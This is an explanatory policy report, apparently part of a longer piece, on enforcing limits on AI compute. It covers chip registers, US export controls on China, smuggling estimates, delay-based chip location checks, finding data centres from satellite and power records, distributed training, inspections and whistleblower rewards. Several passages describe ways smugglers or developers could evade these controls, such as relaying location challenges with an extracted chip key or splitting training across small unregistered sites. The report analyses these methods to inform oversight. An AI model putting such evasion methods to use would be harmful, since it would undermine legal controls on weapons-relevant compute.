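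Other critics are harsher. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the idea of compute as a chokepoint first became popular among people working on AI alignment, and that Washington think tanks then uncritically supported the resulting policies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already shown that chips aren't a permanent chokepoint. It expects people to get around any single control point, so it recommends several layers, including compute thresholds and control over access to finished models.

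Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to erode most controls on compute over time, and suggest that such controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. If they are right, chips can still be the right control point for a rule that has to work for the next few years, provided governments use the delay to prepare.

Several control points together also cover more than any one alone. Chip makers can report how many chips exist, cloud providers can report who is renting them, and electricity companies can report where large loads are. If a developer released a frontier-level model that its known chips couldn't have trained, an authority would have to suspect hidden hardware, a copied model or a much more efficient method. If the explanation was a copied model or a more efficient method, counting chips would no longer be enough, even if the count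 was accurate.

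## Tracking AI chips from factory to owner

An accurate count of AI chips at the factory soon goes out of date unless someone records where the chips go. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that export officials have no reliable way to learn where chips end up. One remedy is a register that would track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard, much as countries keep records of aircraft.

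### What the register would record

IAPS suggests that an entry might hold a unique identifier for the chip, the name of the company that bought it and where it is being used. Somebody has to report at each stage of a chip's life to keep the entries accurate.

| Stage | What goes on record | Who reports | How a chip could drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | identifier of each finished chip | designer and packaging company | the factory understates its output |
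| Sale or transfer | seller, buyer, delivery address | both parties | a front company buys the chip and resells it |
| Export | licence, destination, intended user | exporter | the buyer ships the chip on to another country |
| Use | repeated confirmation of location | owner | the owner fakes the confirmation |
| Destruction | identifier of the scrapped chip | owner and a witness | the owner declares a working chip dead |

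Production is the easiest stage to cover because few factories can make or package advanced chips. An authority can also compare a factory's figures with its suppliers'. If memory makers sell 800,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory for a chip that uses eight, the packaging company can make at most 100,000 of those chips. If it reports only 90,000, someone has to account for the other 80,000 stacks, which may be in storage, scrapped, or in undeclared chips.

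Following the chips by hand after that is expensive. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. A register would instead collect a report from the buyer and the seller in every sale, so if one failed to report, the other's report would reveal the omission. If the buyer and seller collude, their reports will agree and the register will be wrong.

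The authority also needs help from countries that chips pass through. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the US had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers wouldn't "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

The identifier has to be hard to remove or copy, unlike a printed serial number. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in 2025 cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who learned that inspectors were coming. The smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other equipment.

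A secret key stored inside the chip is a better identifier. The chip can sign a message with the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. But Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key and use it elsewhere. They propose recognising a chip by its hardware fingerprint, meaning its measurable quirks. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

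Unless destroyed chips are recorded, an owner could explain any missing chip by saying that it broke. If 2% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips failed each year, owners would write off about 400,000, more than twelve times the 32,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days. An authority could require owners to hand in dead chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

### Who owns the chips now

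Nobody has to keep a register like this yet, but outsiders can estimate who owns most AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to an owning company. Epoch AI estimates total sales from chip companies' earnings, analysts' research and press reports, rather than by counting serial numbers, then divides those sales among buyers using similar evidence.

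Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google has about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.

The remaining 4.5 million chips belong to owners that Epoch AI doesn't track separately. Epoch AI thinks the most important are probably neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, operates 850 megawatts of data centre capacity. Other chips belong to national AI projects outside the US, businesses that prefer to own their hardware, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories.

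Most of these owners are unknown only in the sense that public figures don't show how many chips each has. It is public knowledge, for example, that Nvidia sells to CoreWeave. Some of the unexplained chips were a bookkeeping error. Until April 2026, Epoch AI failed to subtract all of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which inflated it by about a million H100-equivalents, according to its changelog (Epoch AI (2026)). An inspector who tried to trace every chip in that category would have been looking for some that didn't exist.

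Even when a regulator knows who owns a chip, it may not know who uses it or where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so they barely appear in the ownership figures. The figures also don't record which country a chip is in. Sales usually enter the estimates when the chip company delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers and ships them somewhere else.

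### US rules on chips for China

The biggest real-world test of chip tracking is the US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these controls are based on the assumption that officials can check who uses a chip after it is sold, detect resale through other countries, and stop restricted companies from renting the same computing power. The controls don't give officials any of these abilities.

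An exporter needs a licence to send chips above certain performance limits to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department added a limit on performance density, which takes account of a chip's size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new limit was meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips.

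The US government has since changed its mind more than once about which chips China may have. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the limits, but in April 2025 the US required a licence for that too. The US relented in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In November 2025 the US decided to withhold the newer Blackwell generation, but in December it decided to allow exports of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

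A year later, officials can still license H200 sales to China case by case, but Blackwell chips remain off limits. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so that an administration couldn't quickly reverse the policy.

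The 2023 rules also tried to cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A supplier needs a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company whose ultimate parent is Chinese. But the rules didn't cover renting. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, couldn't buy a rack of servers without a licence but could rent the same rack from a Malaysian data centre. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says Chinese companies have rented capacity abroad in this way.

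Suppliers may also have read the rule as covering only the company that received the chips. In November 2026 the department said the rule had always covered purchases on behalf of a Chinese-owned company, and data centres where such a company remotely used more than half the computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that officials advised anyone who had broken the rule to report themselves. Earlier that month, Nvidia had told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

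A rule in effect since 19 November 2026 goes further. It requires a supplier to get a licence for any data centre in the world that it knows will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 units.

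At the speed Meta got from its chips, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days. That is about 2.3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but more than twice the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The rule adds together data centres linked to work as one. A Chinese company could presumably still rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites, though training one model across them would be harder.

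The rule also applies after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips installed at a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator later rents to Chinese companies above the limit. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also generally need a licence, because officials think buyers there are too likely to pass chips on.

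The government may not have the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The department had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

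### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. It is also about twenty times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the chips are split among many buyers, and no single developer is known to have that many.

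The estimate combines two calculations. For the first, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had left legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal, by the likely number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bought without a middleman.

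| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| A ChinaTalk analyst | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk's figure and Epoch AI's resale calculation both draw on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, and some of the same cases appear on both sides of Epoch AI's estimate. The estimated total also depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that investigators have detected. If they have found 200,000 chips, the total is 2 million at a detection rate of 10%, 800,000 at 25%, and 250,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's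 central guess of about 25% is based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at an American server maker of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent most of them to China through brokers. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, and the allegations aren't proven. Other prosecutions describe similar routes. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions a November 2025 indictment over chips allegedly routed through Thailand and Malaysia.

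The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but press reports say Nvidia's inspections found equipment equal to only about 86,000. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A register confirming where each chip was would have left much less in dispute.

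Customs records provide a separate check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may not have held AI chips. Tracing particular shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), a research group that searches public records for illicit trade, found $13.4 million of chips moving along these routes and considers that almost certainly an undercount.

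The controls fail to stop a lot of smuggling, but they do restrict supply. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they could easily get chips legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's median estimate, China has obtained more foreign computing power illegally than legally, and still has far less than Google.

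### Measuring distance by delay

In most of the smuggling cases, chips were shipped to a permitted country and then moved out of it. Location verification is meant to catch this by checking that a chip is where its owner says it is.

GPS is a poor way to do this. It works badly inside data centres, and IAPS says someone can fake a GPS signal with equipment costing about $200. Measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message is less precise but harder to fake:

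1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key for that chip.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signals could have covered in that time.

The number has to be random so that the owner can't prepare a signature in advance. The calculation is

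**greatest distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2**

Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, or 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away, because the signal has to go there and back. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip takes some time to sign its reply.

An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Delay is therefore good evidence that a chip is near a server but poor evidence that it is far away. Radio links carry signals at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km.

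For export controls, the verifier only has to show that a chip isn't in China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest large part of China, so a reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds would be enough to show this, even with the cautious figure. This is much harder to show in Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. If signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, a server there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. Someone would have to put trusted servers close to each data centre in such places.

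IAPS estimates that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Chips would need repeated checks, because one that passes today could be shipped elsewhere next week. A registered chip that stops responding is also a reason to send an inspector.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has built software that customers can choose to install and that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* (December 2025). It would support Blackwell chips first because they have better security features than older generations.

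The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, is no longer optional for some companies. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the US would have to use it so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that Nvidia will also continue to inspect sites after delivery.

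Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world total. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a customer that refuses. Nvidia could presumably stop supplying that customer, but the decision would be Nvidia's, and it profits from the sale.

As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would legally require companies to add location verification to export-controlled chips within six months, and exporters to report diversion or tampering, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

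The bill, which was not yet law at that point, would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad, as Eastland describes it. The two could be quite different in practice, because location tracking gives the authority a signed reply to an outside server that it can check, while an inventory kept by the owner is only as trustworthy as the owner.

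### The case against tracking

The technical objection to location checks is that determined smugglers will beat them. Someone who extracts a chip's key could put it in a machine in Singapore and have that machine answer every challenge while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Private fibre lines can also carry replies faster than the ordinary internet, so a system that judged distance by typical internet speeds would place the chip closer than it is. Calculating distance from the speed of light avoids this error, but gives a looser limit on how far away the chip could be.

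IAPS concedes that moderately skilled attackers could manipulate delay-based checks. But it argues that cheating on a few chips is much easier than cheating on thousands, especially if each chip is listed in a register that inspectors can compare with what is in the building. That seems right for a reseller trying to make money, but is less convincing for a government, which could afford to take chips apart and would have months to practise.

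Chip companies worry about lost sales. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill could raise Nvidia's compliance costs. Supporters answer that reliable tracking could increase sales, because the US would have less reason to restrict whole countries. A Malaysian data centre that can prove its chips are still in Malaysia should find it easier to get a licence. These benefits depend on officials relaxing the rules in return, but the November rule added licence requirements without promising to lift them for buyers who accept tracking.

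Foreign governments may not trust an American company's monitoring software. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (hidden ways to get into a chip) in the H20. Nvidia's security chief responded that secret backdoors are dangerous and that its chips had none. A delay check doesn't need a backdoor, because the owner can know exactly what the chip sends, and the reply reveals little more than a rough distance. But IAPS also suggests that regulators could one day disable chips that fail to prove their location, and a buyer might reasonably fear that a tracking requirement would lead to that.

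An American system also covers only the chips that American companies sell. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the leading source of new AI computing power in China. An international cap would require registering Huawei's chips too.

Finally, millions of chips are already in use without the function. Nvidia has said it is looking at options for older generations, and a software update could probably add the function to many chips whose owners have nothing to hide. Older chips also fall behind and wear out, so a requirement for new chips that began now would still eventually cover most computing power. The update wouldn't reach the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken into China, because whoever has them won't install it.

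## Finding data centres and undeclared training

Smugglers can keep a chip off a register and ignore its location checks, but the chip still needs a building, electricity and cooling. An authority that has lost track of thousands of chips can therefore look for the data centre that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail. Even if it succeeds, someone still has to find out what the chips are doing.

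### How outsiders find a data centre

Most data centres aren't secret. Researchers at Epoch AI, which publishes a catalogue of large AI data centres, usually first hear of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or somebody else's database, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They then look for official documents. Data centres keep backup diesel generators, which pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit. The application may include the address, the owner, blueprints, and the number and power of the generators. The generators' combined power is often close to the site's maximum power demand, although some of the largest new sites have much less backup.

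The owner's name may not reveal who is behind a data centre. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Suppliers may know more, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and confidential records to find undeclared sites.

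Satellite images can then confirm a site. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A large building surrounded by lorries and loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse. When the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. It recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

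Satellite images are most useful during construction, when a large area of ground changes over several months. They can also show that a company's account is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from earlier that month show unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August, unless the company meant something else by "steel structures".

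Once construction ends, cooling equipment gives the best clue to a site's size. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from the size and number of its fans, then calculates

**power for computing = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ overhead**

Estimates of a data centre's power use based on its cooling equipment include an overhead for heat from lights and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives the building a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building that was far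 too small to use that much, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

The method works in less open countries too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts for computing and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what an H100 needs. A ninety-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would draw about 67 megawatts on these chips, compared with 32 on H100s, so China's less efficient chips should make its data centres easier to find.

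Electricity companies can look for data centres by searching their records for customers who use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate. Most offices and shops use much less at night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The records also omit sites that generate their own electricity, and a foreign government may refuse to share its country's records.

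Infrared images may help find data centres when electricity records aren't available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures, since its chips run and need cooling all day. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take infrared images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to make out individual buildings.

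Neighbours can also help check what operators declare. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. People concerned about the site had it photographed from an aeroplane in spring 2025, and the pictures showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The case shows how quickly outsiders can check an operator's declaration when they already know where the data centre is.

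### What the catalogue covers

In late November 2026, the catalogue contained 96 sites that could together use 15.1 gigawatts for computing, according to Epoch AI. That is an average of 157 megawatts per site, about five times the power needed for a ninety-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier version of the catalogue and report that the listed sites held about 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI now estimates that the catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The newer figure is higher partly because the catalogue has grown and partly because this figure measures computing capacity instead of the number of chips. Faster chips add more capacity, and they tend to be in large new sites, which the catalogue is more likely to include.

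So around half of the world's AI computing capacity is probably at sites that aren't in Epoch AI's catalogue. Nearly all of these sites could be missing without being secret, because Epoch AI starts with the largest, has looked mainly in the US, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing and could together hold a lot of computing power. A company could do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at one of these smaller sites without hiding anything.

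Sites in the catalogue can also be hard to interpret. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Epoch AI also often can't tell who is using a site, because cloud companies keep many of their agreements with developers secret. A regulator with legal powers could ask the cloud companies.

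### How small a site can be and still stand out

Smaller data centres are harder to find because they look like ordinary buildings and there are more of them. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of cooling equipment with Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates of the number of data centres.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling seen from above | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
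|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because it can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s is harder to spot because it fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

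Koopmanschap and Barten therefore draw the line for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts. The 32-megawatt site needed for a ninety-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP should be visible. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP draws about 3.2 megawatts, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about 0.3. **Satellites could therefore miss a run at the EU's threshold, or at the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.**

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes mainly from a test of a program, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images as data centres or other buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might recognise some in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis,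 and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a search. Suppose a program recognises every large data centre but wrongly flags one in a thousand other buildings. In a country with a million large buildings, someone would have to check about a thousand that aren't data centres.

The Federation of American Scientists, however, thinks satellites are poorly suited to finding data centres that analysts don't already know about, because even a site of 50 to 100 megawatts or more may look like any other large building. This doesn't contradict the classifier test, since recognising a data centre in a given picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. Searching is also expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering the land area of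 the US once would cost at least $140 million. Free images can show cleared land and new buildings, but are too coarse to show cooling fans.

Undeclared training will become harder to find as technology improves, because it will need less power. If chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, and training methods need a third as much computing each year for the same result, the power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. A model that needs a 32-megawatt site today would need less than 10 megawatts in about nine months.

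All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal. That range includes the 32,000 H100s needed for a ninety-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Comparing satellite images with electricity records helps, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. But an operator careful enough to fool one of these checks will probably prepare for both.

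### Training spread over distant sites

A developer may not need to put all its chips in one place. In ordinary training, though, the chips share their corrections to the model after every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a full set of corrections could be about as large as the weights. An office internet line would need nearly two hours to send it after each step, and training takes a great many steps.

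With newer methods, the sites communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average their changes, and each continues from the result. If they do this every 50 steps instead of every step, they send about a fiftieth as much data. The best-known version is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). It is less efficient than training in one place because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned.

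The largest published model trained this way is Covenant-72B, released in 2026. It has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about half of MIRI's proposed cap and one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. About 150 H100s in a single building could do the same computing in ninety days. Covenant-72B was trained on much less text than Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, but performed about as well. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2026, lets a training run continue when some of its hardware fails and combine different types of chip.

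*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that distributed training could allow training runs above current legal thresholds across groups of chips, with each group too small to require registration under existing proposals.

Nobody has demonstrated this at the frontier. Rahman based the simulation's main estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. For now, developers with nothing to hide prefer a large data centre because it is cheaper and easier to maintain. A strict cap would give some of them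 a reason to accept the extra cost.

### Counting chips and memory

Spreading a training run over many buildings makes it harder to see from above, but it requires more chips because it is less efficient. If a spread-out run is half as efficient, a developer needs 64,000 H100s to match 32,000 in one place. Rahman therefore regards a chip register as one of the best defences, because it tracks the chips wherever their owner puts them.

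The register still has to include most of the world's chips, and those that smugglers have already taken into China won't be on it.

Rahman also proposes requiring owners to register any group of chips that exceeds a certain amount of memory, as well as any that exceeds a certain speed. The training methods that need the least communication require each site to hold a complete copy of the model. This takes several times as much memory as the weights alone, because the software also has to keep track of corrections to the weights. A memory limit therefore restricts how large a model an unregistered site can easily train. A speed limit does this less reliably, because some chips have much more memory than others of the same speed.

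A memory limit would make spread-out training more expensive, though still possible. The lower the limit, the more university departments, hospitals and small companies with no connection to frontier models would have to register their computers, and the more declarations officials would have to read. Rahman, who works at MIRI, proposes the memory limit as an amendment to MIRI's draft treaty.

Officials could look for signs of training in internet traffic, but this seems less promising. When training happens in one building, the chips exchange corrections over internal cables, so an outsider sees little of it. Rahman doubts that monitoring traffic or limiting connection speeds would stop a determined developer who uses several sites.

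### Short-notice inspections

A satellite image or an electricity bill may give officials a reason to suspect a building, but someone usually has to go inside to confirm that it holds AI chips. Arms control has long combined declarations with visits. Baker describes how states under nuclear safeguards declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check that nobody is using declared facilities for weapons.

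To find hidden data centres, inspectors also need access to undeclared sites, and the precedents for this are weaker. Baker notes that the treaty banning all nuclear tests would allow inspections after remote sensors detect a suspicious event, but it isn't on course to enter into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Such a demand accuses another government of cheating, and an inspection that finds nothing is embarrassing.

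Inspectors of AI data centres would face this political problem too. They would also have to arrive within days of asking, because an owner can remove servers from a building much more quickly than a state can dismantle a uranium enrichment plant. Inside the US, an agency would normally need the owner's consent or a warrant, and a judge might not issue a warrant because of an unusual electricity bill.

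Officials could feasibly visit every known data centre. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. A hundred inspectors working in pairs, with each pair visiting one site a day for 200 days a year, could make 10,000 visits a year and cover them all in one to three years. The true number of data centres is likely to be higher, because the estimate probably leaves out many that companies built for their own use, as well as some in China.

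Visits to known sites would still miss data centres that nobody has identified as such. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes checking known data centres for hidden rooms where an operator could keep undeclared chips. It says that a well-hidden site whose staff kept it secret would be hard to find even with the methods combined.

### Following the money

Large payments can reveal a hidden data centre. Epoch AI estimates the full cost, including chips, at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. At that rate, a site that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days would cost about $1.2 billion, and one for 10²⁵ FLOP about $120 million. Banks would normally notice a new company with no obvious business making payments of that size. A site for 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $12 million, which is an ordinary investment for a medium-sized company.

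Banks already monitor payments for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the authorities. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes a similar method for finding undeclared AI data centres. Investigators would look at purchases of processors, memory, racks, cooling equipment and generators, and at imports of servers, including orders that a buyer has split between several companies. They would compare these with building permits, new leases, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but a company that appears in most of them and has no known data centre would merit an inspection.

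The method depends on records, so it works best in countries where companies have to keep them and officials can demand them. It would work less well against a government that pays for a secret project out of its own budget, or a large technology company that already buys this equipment every month.

### Rewarding people who talk

A data centre needs people to build it, run it and supply it, and any of them might talk. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of reporting what they know, the chance that at least one does is

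**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it, a project known to 50 people has a 64% chance of being reported, while one known to 10 people has an 18% chance. Small sites are therefore harder to discover this way too. A reward might help. If it raised each person's chance from 2% to 5%, the project known to 10 people would have a 40% chance of being reported. These figures are only a guide, because they treat each person's decision as independent, and people influence one another.

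A long or widely spread project gives people more opportunities to report it. Each additional site has a landlord, an electricity supplier and someone to repair the machines. Rahman expects the chance of discovery to grow over the life of an illegal project, which pushes developers towards shorter runs with less total compute. However, an informant at one small site may know nothing about the others, and investigators could struggle to prove that the site's chips were part of a larger run.

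The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report chip smuggling. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025, and it passed the US Senate on 20 May 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds' bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. It would create a programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Rocco, in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, writes that the programme would offer informants financial awards, confidentiality and protection from retaliation. Rocco's organisation, ARI, supports the bill.

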